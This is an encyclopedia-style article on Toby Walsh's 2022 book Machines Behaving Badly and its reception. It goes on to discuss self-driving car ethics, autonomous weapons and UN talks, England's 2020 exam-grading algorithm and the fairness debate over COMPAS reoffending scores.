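# Toby Walsh's Machines Behaving Badly: The Morality of AI (2022)

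## The book, its author and its reception

*Machines Behaving Badly: The Morality of AI* (2022) is a book for general readers by Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Walsh argues that people cannot build machines that behave morally, at least today, and should therefore keep the most important decisions for themselves. He also blames people and companies for most of the harm that AI does. Ron Roth reports in AI and Faith's *A Review of Toby Walsh’s Machines Behaving Badly* that Walsh suggests "The People Making Machines Behave Badly" as an alternative title.

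### Toby Walsh

Much of Walsh's research is in constraint programming and social choice. In constraint programming, a person writes down the conditions a solution has to meet, such as no teacher being in two classrooms at once, and a general-purpose solver searches for a solution that meets them all. Social choice is the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as an election does.

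Outside his research, Walsh has campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. In July 2015 he and Stuart Russell, a fellow AI researcher, announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the early signatories. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), shows 34,378 signatories.

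Walsh was also a key organiser of a 2017 letter to the United Nations from 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries, including Elon Musk. Its press release, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), presents the letter as a call for a ban. The letter itself, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, is milder. The founders ask governments to prevent an arms race and "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without using the word "ban". Morris (2017) is headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, but its first sentence refers to "strict oversight".

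On 16 June 2022, six weeks after the book came out in Australia, the Russian foreign ministry barred Walsh and others on a list of 121 Australians from the country "indefinitely", as Free Malaysia Today's *Russia blacklists 121 ‘Russophobic’ Australians, including journalists* (2022) reported. In The Conversation's *Bet you’re on the list*, Walsh counts 120 people, because the ministry had listed one air force officer twice. He blames his ban on an interview he gave to *The Australian* that April about the POM-3, a Russian landmine with a sensor that detects approaching footsteps. Russia claimed that AI in the mine could recognise friendly soldiers. Walsh called the claim absurd, because Russian and Ukrainian footsteps shake the ground in the same way. His evidence for the link is circumstantial, since it rests on the journalist who wrote the article being the only technology reporter on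 the list.

Walsh's first popular book was *It's Alive!*, a history of AI published in Britain as *Android Dreams*. His second, *2062*, is about AI's effects on society. Australian Book Review's *Moral machines* treats *Machines Behaving Badly* as the last of a trilogy. He has since published *Faking It* (2023), *The Shortest History of AI* (2025) and, in September 2026, *God AI*, on what happens when machines become smarter than people.

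### Publication and contents

La Trobe University Press, an imprint of Black Inc., published *Machines Behaving Badly* in Australia on 3 May 2022. Flint, an imprint of The History Press, published it in Britain on 26 May.

Walsh begins with the technology and its makers. In the opening chapter, "AI", he contrasts Hollywood's killer robots with the software people already use. "The People" is about the small, mostly male community that builds AI and the philosophies popular there, such as techno-libertarianism, the belief that governments should leave technology alone. "The Companies" covers the wealth and conduct of the largest technology firms.

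Most of the moral philosophy is in the middle of the book. "Autonomy" covers self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. In "Humans v. Machines" Walsh considers whether life, free will, emotion and consciousness set people apart from computers in ways that matter to ethics. "Ethical Rules" compares codes of conduct for machines, starting with the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

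"Fairness" covers automated decisions in schools, policing and the courts, and "Privacy" covers what others do with people's personal data. "The Planet" weighs AI's effects on the climate. Klikauer (2023), in *Toby Walsh. Machines Behaving Badly*, quotes Walsh's estimate that training GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, produced 85,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as four people flying business class from London to Sydney and back. Walsh thinks computing as a whole uses less than 1 per cent of the world's energy. He is also troubled by how AI is used. Korpela (2022), in *Toby Walsh (2022) Machines Behaving Badly*, highlights the passage on technology companies that help oil companies to extract fossil fuels more efficiently. But Walsh expects AI to cut emissions from transport, which causes about a quarter of the global total.

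"The Way Ahead" contains Walsh's conclusions and remedies. An epilogue, "The Child of Our Brains", is set in 2061. It left Arif (2024), in a piece also titled *Machines Behaving Badly*, wondering how later generations will judge the decisions people are making now.

### AI as Walsh saw it in 2022

Walsh wrote the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it describes AI as it was then. He warns readers against thinking of AI as a single thing. He writes that AI is a collection of technologies, just as human intelligence is a collection of skills. Each of these technologies was narrow AI, built for one kind of task, such as recognising speech or predicting which offenders will commit another crime.

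Many of these systems depend on machine learning, in which a program works out patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a speech recogniser this way, engineers collect many hours of recordings with correct transcripts. The program produces its own transcripts and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to bring its transcripts closer to the correct ones. It then uses those numbers to transcribe voices that were not in the recordings. Because the program picks up whatever is in the examples, it also picks up their gaps and the prejudices of the people who produced them. This built-in weakness matters a good deal to Walsh's argument.

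General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of problems, as people do. Walsh wrote that researchers had made "almost no progress" towards it and could not build a machine as intelligent as a two-year-old. He thought superintelligence, a machine much more capable than any human across most tasks, was even further off and deserved less attention than the harm that systems built for narrow tasks were already doing.

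This sober view went against the mood of the time. Korpela cites a Stanford University estimate that investors put 67.9 billion US dollars into AI in 2020. Weeks after the book appeared, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA might be sentient, and Google suspended him. Walsh's picture of the technology is now out of date. He saw almost no progress towards AI with a broad range of abilities, but a single language model can now write essays, program computers and prove theorems.

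### The thesis

For Walsh, a moral machine must capture human values, and people must be able to hold it accountable for its decisions. "We cannot today build moral machines", he concludes in the last chapter. In a passage that Roth quotes for AI and Faith, he only suspects that nobody will ever build one, but in another, which Klikauer quotes, he is certain: "Machines will always and only ever be machines." His reasons concern what machines are made of, above all their inability to suffer. The practical argument depends only on the weakest of these claims, that we cannot build moral machines today.

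From there he infers that people should "limit the decisions that we hand over to machines". Klikauer calls this "a rather logical and inevitable conclusion", but it requires the further premise that some decisions need a decision-maker who has values or can answer for the outcome. Without that premise, the argument would also apply to a thermostat, which has no values and answers to nobody, yet no one objects to letting it make decisions. Korpela sensibly takes Walsh to mean "high-stakes decisions", though this leaves open where the stakes become high. Most people would probably count the choice to kill someone as high-stakes, but marking an exam is less clear. A defender of automation could reply that a marking program needs only to be fairer than the teacher it replaces, as long as some official answers for having used it.

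Walsh gives that defender some help by opening the chapter on fairness with four advantages of automated decisions. He expects computers to be more consistent than people and, in principle, more transparent in how they reach a result. Their designers can leave race and gender out of the data, which he regards as only a first step against bias. And a decision based on data leaves evidence, so someone can check whether it was fair and correct it. These advantages don't undo his conclusion, because he also claims that AI should meet a higher standard than people do. Aloni (2023), in *Moral machines*, sets out the two grounds for this claim. Nobody can probably hold a machine accountable, and lawmakers and engineers can demand more of machines than of people. If Walsh is right, a program that only equals the average teacher is not good enough.

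Walsh does not expect the handover to stop while people argue about it, so the last part of his thesis concerns what to do in the meantime. He wants better technology, tighter regulation and a public that understands both. Better technology would have properties such as explainability (a person can follow the reasons for a decision), auditability (an outsider can inspect how the system reached it) and robustness (the system keeps working when conditions change). He also sees promise in running AI on people's own devices instead of in the cloud, so that their data stays with them. He is prepared for regulation to go as far as bans, and Arif notes that Walsh considers even partial bans worth having.

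The ending is hopeful about machines used for the right tasks. According to Cosford, in *IA Book Club*, Walsh thinks they can free people from dirty, dull, difficult or dangerous work, and he would rather people valued their creativity and mortality than tried to become superintelligent immortals.

### Reception

Most reviewers recommended the book. Korpela, a lawyer writing in the journal *Law, Technology and Humans*, thought it timely and found the three remedies convincing. The only limitation he names is that no one can predict how humanity will overcome the ethical problems of an automated society, which Walsh could hardly have avoided. Klikauer, who teaches management at Western Sydney University, called it "an exquisite book" in *Philosophy in Review*. A longer version of his review, *Thomas Klikauer’s Review of Machines Behaving Badly* (2023), covers Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest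 and its following among programmers in more detail.

Arif, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, judged the book balanced and readable, and valued its warnings about military AI. Cosford, a medical practitioner, found it "engaging, informative and enjoyable", but noted that readers may not share all of Walsh's views. The reviewer for *Engineering and Technology*, the magazine of the IET, a British engineers' institution, thought Walsh's decades in the field set the book apart from many others on AI ethics. The reviewer also found little-known information about the people and companies in AI throughout the first third.

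The lawyer, management scholar, defence analyst and doctor who reviewed the book are the sort of readers Walsh was writing for, so their approval is good evidence that he explains things well. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because they mostly retell his cases and none of them tries to check any.

The newspaper reviews are harder to judge, because listings for *Machines Behaving Badly* reproduce only a favourable sentence from each. Lizzie O'Shea, in *The Saturday Paper*, saw Walsh's caution as a counterweight to "breathless utopianism". *The Age* praised his attack on the fallacy that computers never lie. Some booksellers also quote a *Financial Times* line about a "sparky book", but the publisher Hurst prints the same line as praise for *Android Dreams*, so it evidently refers to that earlier work. Roth's favourable review for AI and Faith repeats much of Korpela's wording, including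 the supposed limitation, so it is not an independent verdict.

The one substantial dissent came from Dante Aloni, a doctoral student at Monash University who studies how automated systems affect people and social life. In Australian Book Review, he praised Walsh for attending to the relationships people form with machines and for offering no easy fixes, and he thought the explanations of particular technologies were excellent. But he criticised the treatment of ethics, writing that the book "never goes beyond the ethical haunts promoted by Silicon Valley".

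Aloni objects partly to Walsh's fondness for lists. He writes that the analysis bogs down when Walsh compares sets of principles "from Asimov to the European Union", and the habit limits the critique as well as slowing the prose. Aloni wanted an account of what makes a person or a society moral, from which one could work out what to ask of machines. The book does leave a gap here. Walsh says that a moral machine would capture human values, but also that there is "no universal set of ethical values" for AI to follow. A list of desirable properties does not settle whose values the machine would capture.

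Aloni's own illustration is less persuasive. He faults Walsh for calling autonomy "an entirely novel problem" when philosophers have discussed it since ancient Greece, but Walsh's claim is about machines. His next sentence, which Klikauer quotes, says that no earlier machine could make decisions independently of its human masters.

The disagreement over lists reflects a deeper one about power. Walsh has written programs that plan routes for fleets of trucks, and he reports that such programs routinely cut costs, distance and emissions by a tenth. Aloni responds that this kind of efficiency has long led to more consumption and more surveillance. He says Amazon's same-day delivery, for example, led to more advertising and more trucks on the road. He is equally doubtful about AI that runs on personal devices, and asks who would build it when technology companies make their money from data they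 can share.

Klikauer read the book as an exposure of corporations that use AI "often to the detriment of society", and much of it supports this reading. Walsh attacks techno-libertarianism and the tax arrangements of large technology firms, and he calls for regulation and bans that the industry does not want. Aloni's charge does not fit those chapters, but it fits the remedies better. A technology company can endorse explainability, fairness and transparency without giving up any power, and Walsh says less about who would force it to give up power.

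## Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

Aloni rejects Walsh's claim that autonomy is "an entirely novel problem", and suggests that ancient Greek philosophy could help the people who develop AI. But Aloni and Walsh use the word in different senses. Political philosophers use it to mean a person's ability to make an informed decision without coercion, while engineers call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task without a human approving each step. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the engineer's sense, even though it has no will to coerce.

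Aloni anticipates this defence but thinks Walsh's examples rule it out. That is hard to accept, because Walsh's main examples are cars and weapons. The objection would be stronger if it concerned responsibility. Roman law held owners liable for damage their animals did, so people have long had to decide who pays when something acts without its owner's approval. Walsh's claim is also a little too strong for machines. A landmine explodes without anyone's approval, and since the 1970s warships have carried automatic guns that find and shoot at incoming missiles. But a self-driving car or an armed drone may have to act among bystanders, in situations its designers did not foresee.

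### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five people on it and the other with one. Most people would steer towards the one person, yet most also think that a doctor must not kill one patient to make a medicine that saves five. Philosophers have since invented many versions of this "trolley problem". *Social Impact*, a textbook chapter, explains that philosophers use these versions to study whether people are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow.

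Self-driving cars seem to turn the puzzle into a design requirement. If a car's brakes fail and every path ahead would kill someone, the software will still send it down one of them. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched a website, the Moral Machine, to ask the public which path the car should take. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

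Each visitor saw 13 crashes that the car could not avoid. In each, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they thought was better. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of people in each group, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site combined these features at random, so the researchers could estimate the average effect of each one separately. Age had one of the largest effects. Visitors spared the younger characters about three times in four, and the chance of sparing them was 49 percentage points higher than the chance of sparing the older ones.

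The other strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Visitors only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. It was stronger in a cluster made up of Latin America and places with French influence, as was the preference for women. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The public's answers also conflicted with the 2017 advice of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which said that cars must not choose victims by personal features such as age.

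Walsh has three objections to using such results to program a car. First, people say one thing and do another, like the dieter who eats a plate of doughnuts. Second, the site's visitors were not a balanced sample, since many were young, college-educated men. Third, morality changes over time, and AI and Faith gives his examples: democracies once allowed slavery and denied women the vote. It also reports his conclusion that a machine's morals cannot be a "blurred average" of what people tend to do.

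Awad and colleagues concede much of this. Their visitors chose to take part, they acknowledge, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as final. But they point out that the results match cultural differences known from other surveys, and that their visitors probably resemble the first people who will buy driverless cars. They also expect preferences to change once real cars kill identifiable people, and offer their data as a baseline for measuring the change.

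The Moral Machine researchers later addressed whether people would act as they say, in a reply to two psychologists. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine website had created some of the preferences it measured, because visitors could not ask the car to ignore a person's age or sex. They put similar questions to 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was an option.

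In their reply, the Moral Machine researchers say they had to rely on hypothetical choices because nobody could yet observe real ones. They also point out that the first two options used the word "kill" but the third, equal treatment, did not, which made equality sound painless. When Bigman and Gray reworded that option in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The website's own data help to settle the matter, because some 585,000 visitors had also set sliders to show how much each feature should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Their settings still favoured the young but, unlike their choices in the crash scenarios, did not favour people of high social status.

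Walsh is right that a person's answers can conflict, and here two sets of answers conflicted before anyone had acted. This counts most against treating the results as instructions. The 2018 paper mostly avoids doing so, but some of its researchers went further in a proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises that proposal. A survey can show what people believe is right or wrong, but a popular belief may still be mistaken.

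The scenarios also assume that a car can identify exactly who is in the road and predict who will die, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic. A real car must act on uncertain information in a fraction of a second. Making it brake earlier can save more people than programming it to rank victims.

### Crash rates and liability

The best evidence on whether driverless cars crash less than human drivers comes from Waymo, a company that sells rides in them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares crash rates for the company's cars, driving with nobody at the wheel, to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, though the margin of error is wide because such crashes are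 rare.

That is a large difference, even allowing for Waymo's interest in the result. It applies only to Waymo's cars in the parts of a few American cities where the company chose to operate, and it does not yet cover deaths separately. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet that drove as well as they do might have had none in 56.7 million miles.

Courts and lawmakers have meanwhile assigned liability to people and companies without having to decide whether a car can be a moral agent. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about 243 million US dollars. The car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when it killed a young woman while the driver reached for his dropped phone. Autopilot requires an attentive driver,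 so the case does not settle who is liable when there is no driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses that more directly. While a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how it drives, and a licensed company is responsible for its behaviour.

### The case for limiting autonomous weapons

Walsh's first worry about autonomous weapons is an arms race. Korpela reports that the book names Turkey, Russia, the United States and Australia as investing heavily in these weapons. The book's most alarming example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater craft that carries a nuclear warhead and is meant to operate autonomously, so a fault in it could start a nuclear war.

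The next problem is whether a weapon could follow the laws of war. Under these laws, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They must also avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Software may learn to recognise a tank, but to recognise surrender it has to interpret what a person intends, and there is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. In Korpela's account, even a weapon correctly programmed with the rules could go wrong because of hacking, electromagnetic interference or a broken instrument. A soldier can make a terrible mistake too, but a flaw in shared software could cause thousands of weapons to make the same mistake at once.

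The strongest opposing case starts from the fact that human soldiers sometimes behave badly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), argues that a robot could eventually obey the laws of war better than they do. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can also hold its fire until it is sure of a target, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it first. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. The philosopher Nathan Wood makes the more modest claim that some existing systems distinguish military targets reliably and would sometimes be the better choice, both morally and legally.

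Arkin and Walsh could both be right, because Arkin is arguing about a machine that engineers might build one day and Walsh about those that armies can buy now. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea rarely has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whereas a drone hunting people in a town has to do so constantly. This difference supports the partial bans that Arif says Walsh would accept. Governments could prohibit autonomous weapons that target people while allowing defences against missiles. But inspectors would struggle to enforce such a rule, because a software update may be enough to turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

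Walsh accepts that humans have proved capable of genocide, but Korpela notes that he does not say whether officials who act without restraint are worse than an algorithm that decides for itself. If the officials are the greater danger, a ban on autonomous weapons that leaves them in control does little good. Walsh could have replied that the two dangers add up, because officials who want a massacre currently need soldiers willing to carry it out, and some soldiers refuse. Engineers could build a weapon that would not carry out unlawful orders, but they would be working for the same officials.

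### UN talks and battlefield use

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. The experts also agreed that the laws of war require human judgement and control, though people may exercise that control before the weapon is launched. Support for going further was broad. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries backed a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. Peru's ambassador had just proposed negotiating a draft treaty by 2028.

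The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November and finished before dawn on the 21st without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any country can block the rest. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president confirms that some countries had objected to "negotiate".

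Russia was not the only country to resist binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that two European diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Members now have until 2028 to produce something, which may not be binding. Most of the countries best able to build the weapons are resisting, as one would expect from Walsh's account of an arms race. Stanciuc adds that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

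The extent to which armies already use such weapons is harder to establish. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone had hunted down fighters in Libya the year before, possibly without an operator. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that ten fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has confirmed this. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones have struck targets independently in a few instances, but that such use is not yet widespread. People still control most armed drones, so governments have some time to agree on rules before autonomous ones become common.

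### Why machines should not decide

The cars and the weapons serve the same argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines cannot suffer, so nobody can punish them or make them answer for what they do.
2. Whatever cannot answer for what it does is not a moral agent.
3. Only moral agents should make high-stakes decisions.
4. Therefore machines should not make high-stakes decisions.

In a passage that Aloni quotes, Walsh writes that machines "are made of the wrong stuff to be moral beings". It is plausible that today's machines cannot suffer. An engineer can retrain a faulty car or switch it off, but that is repair, and the car has nothing to regret. Suffering may still be the wrong test of moral responsibility. People born unable to feel physical pain are as responsible for their actions as anyone else. It seems to matter more that they understand what they did and care about it. Walsh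 would deny that machines do either, but then his case rests on their lack of understanding and concern. The material they are made of does not establish that they will always lack both.

Walsh also argues that computers have no free will because they simply follow the instructions in their code. But if human brains obey the laws of physics, people may be in a similar position, and many philosophers think people are responsible anyway, so the argument proves less than he needs. He also seems unsure that what an agent is made of matters so much, since he allows elsewhere in the book that people may have obligations to machines that become conscious.

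A car would not have to be a moral agent if good rules made it reliably do what a moral agent would do. The best-known attempt at such rules is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Walsh finds too simple, according to Korpela. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second tells it to obey people unless that breaks the first law, and the third to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. These laws give no answer to the car with failed brakes, since it breaks the first law whether it swerves or not, and an autonomous weapon breaks that law whenever it works as intended. Awad and colleagues, who disagree with Walsh about much else, similarly point out that Asimov wrote the laws to generate good stories, not to divide unavoidable harm among people.

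The third step is the weakest. If Waymo's cars do cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers, keeping them off the road because nobody can blame a car would leave more people hurt, and having a human driver to blame would do little for the injured. Walsh needs the further premise that either accountability is worth some loss of safety or people will be less safe in the long run without it. He also has to show that the people and companies behind the machine cannot be held accountable in its place.

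The law can largely deal with the harm self-driving cars cause. A company that has to pay for crashes has a reason to prevent them, and an injured person has someone to sue. Autonomous weapons are different, because the people they kill are usually foreigners who cannot take the army or the manufacturer to court. A war crime also generally requires a guilty state of mind, so there may be no one to convict if a drone kills a family that nobody meant to kill.

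The philosopher Robert Sparrow supplies a version of the missing premise in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he argues that an army may fight only if someone can justly be held responsible for the people it kills. With a truly autonomous weapon, he thinks, the programmer could not foresee the killing, the commander could not control it and the machine could not be punished. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. If it puts civilians in less danger than human soldiers would, they see no injustice in using it, provided that governments regulate how companies design and build it.

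Their reply depends on regulation that does not yet exist, and the Geneva talks give little reason to expect it soon. Walsh's argument gives good grounds for keeping people in charge of decisions to kill until that regulation exists, but much weaker grounds for keeping people driving.

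## Exam grades, reoffending scores and face recognition

Software already helps to grade, score and identify millions of people, far more than will ever face an autonomous weapon. Walsh is more sympathetic to machines here. He credits automated decisions with consistency, potential transparency, less bias and, perhaps most crucially, evidence that people can check. His first example of automation going wrong is awkward for this list, because the system had all four advantages.

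### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of COVID-19. Pupils still needed grades, especially the 18-year-olds taking A-levels, which largely decide who gets into which university. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils taking it. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how Ofqual then calculated grades, in enough detail for anyone to follow.

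Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the predictions, because people are better at comparing pupils than at forecasting their results. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Accepting the predictions would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out. Walsh says the algorithm used teachers' predictions, but for most classes it ignored them. At A-level it worked roughly as follows:

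1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and work out the share of pupils who got each grade.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's pupils did better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams they took at 16.
3. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. Move the grade boundaries for the whole country so that the national results match what this year's pupils would be expected to achieve.

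The formula for the second step is P = c + r(q − p). Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who got a given grade or better, p is the share expected from their GCSE results, and q is the share expected for this year's pupils from theirs. The factor r shrinks the adjustment if some pupils' GCSE results are missing. In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7 per cent of past pupils got an A*. This year's group had slightly better GCSE results (q was 6.5 per cent, p was 5.2 per cent and r was 0.89), so the formula gave the school 7.9 per cent. The top three of its 35 pupils therefore got an A*.

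Walsh doesn't mention this adjustment, but it did little for a pupil who stood out at her school. For example, a school might have had 60 pupils take a subject over the past three years, of whom six got a B and none did better. This year it has 20 pupils, with GCSE results similar to those of earlier groups. Their teachers rank Amira first and predict that she will get an A*. Since 10 per cent of past pupils got a B, the algorithm awards two Bs this year. Amira gets a B rather than an A*, because her own work affects her grade only through her place in the ranking.

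Now suppose that Amira's GCSEs are in the top tenth nationally, and that she has replaced a pupil just above the middle. In Ofqual's example subject, pupils in the top tenth had a 79 per cent chance of an A or better and a 36 per cent chance of an A*. For pupils just above the middle, the chances were 7 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Amira therefore raises the expected number of pupils getting an A or better by about 0.7, but the expected number getting an A* by only about 0.4. After rounding, she gets an A, still a grade below her teachers' prediction.

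Ofqual treated small classes differently because a handful of past results is poor evidence. This exception was narrower than Walsh suggests when he writes that classes of fewer than 15 pupils mostly received their teachers' grades. Ofqual measured class size by a kind of average of this year's entries and the total from earlier years. For a class that stays the same size every year, this measure is one and a half times the number of pupils. Teachers' grades stood if the measure was below 5 and were not used if it was 15 or more. Among classes of steady size, a class of three would therefore have kept its teachers' grades, a class of six would have received a blend of teachers' grades and statistical results, and a class of ten would have been graded by the statistics alone.

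But Walsh is right about who gained. Small classes are more common in private schools and in subjects such as Classical Greek. Ofqual's simulations, which assumed generous teachers, implied that the exception would raise the share of A*s in Classical Greek by 12.8 percentage points. Ofqual accepted such increases because offsetting them would have meant lowering the grades of pupils in larger classes. On results day it reported that the share of A-levels graded A or A* had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

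Ofqual nevertheless found no evidence that its process had introduced bias against any demographic or social group. Much of its testing checked whether gaps between groups would grow, and a method that reproduces existing gaps can pass such a test. The method was also fairly accurate on average, although an error of one grade can lose a pupil a university place. When Ofqual tried it on 2019 data, it came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries.

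By Walsh's account, the algorithm lowered about four in ten of the teachers' grades. Students marched in London, and the government gave in. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Walsh replies that it did what its designers intended, and that they had not thought hard enough about what the public would find fair. He sees three problems. The burden fell mostly on pupils at poor state schools, which was unjust. Pupils lost their agency, since they could no longer hope to do brilliantly on the day. And the exam system was already flawed, because it ranks a whole country's pupils on a simple scale and decides their futures on the basis of one afternoon.

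Ofqual's defence doesn't answer the charge of injustice, since accuracy on average doesn't help Amira. Loss of agency explains less of the anger than Walsh suggests, because pupils accepted the teachers' grades that replaced the calculated ones, even though they hadn't sat an exam for those either. His remark that an afternoon's exam seems no better than "the whims of an algorithm" is also hard to reconcile with his point about agency, since an exam, for all its faults, would have let Amira show what she could do.

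### Reoffending scores and predictive policing

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gives a score from 1 to 10, based partly on the defendant's answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire does not ask about race, which Walsh calls a first step towards fairer decisions.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The false positive rate, the share of defendants not arrested again who had such a score, was 45 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of defendants arrested again who had a low score, was 28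 per cent for black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because its predictions were about equally reliable for both races. ProPublica's own figures support the claim about reliability. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly marked as a future criminal.

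*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake changes the figures that Northpointe relied on but has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right, as an invented example shows. A tool scores two groups of 100 people, and 50 people go on to reoffend in group A and 30 in group B. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

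| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 18 |
| Other people the tool flags | 20 | 12 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. In general, the false positive rate is s × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b), where s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and b is the share of the whole group who reoffend. If s and v are the same for two groups, the group with the higher b has the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. The real gap also arose because COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of black reoffenders but only 52 per cent of white ones.

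A court could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it flags anyone in group A. It would then miss more of that group's reoffenders and hold people to different standards because of their group. Walsh counts at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness that machine-learning researchers use. As this example shows, engineers cannot satisfy them all, so somebody has to choose among them.

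The same arithmetic applies to human judges, who also make mistakes about groups with different reoffending rates, but the problem is harder to see because courts seldom record judges' predictions in a form that anyone can check. In that sense COMPAS illustrates Walsh's fourth benefit as well as his complaint. But the conflict does not excuse COMPAS's weak predictions. Given one defendant who reoffends and one who does not, it gives the reoffender the higher score only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Korpela thinks that letting such an unreliable machine make important decisions threatens the rule of law. Formally the judge still decides, but a judge who trusts the score may mostly follow it.

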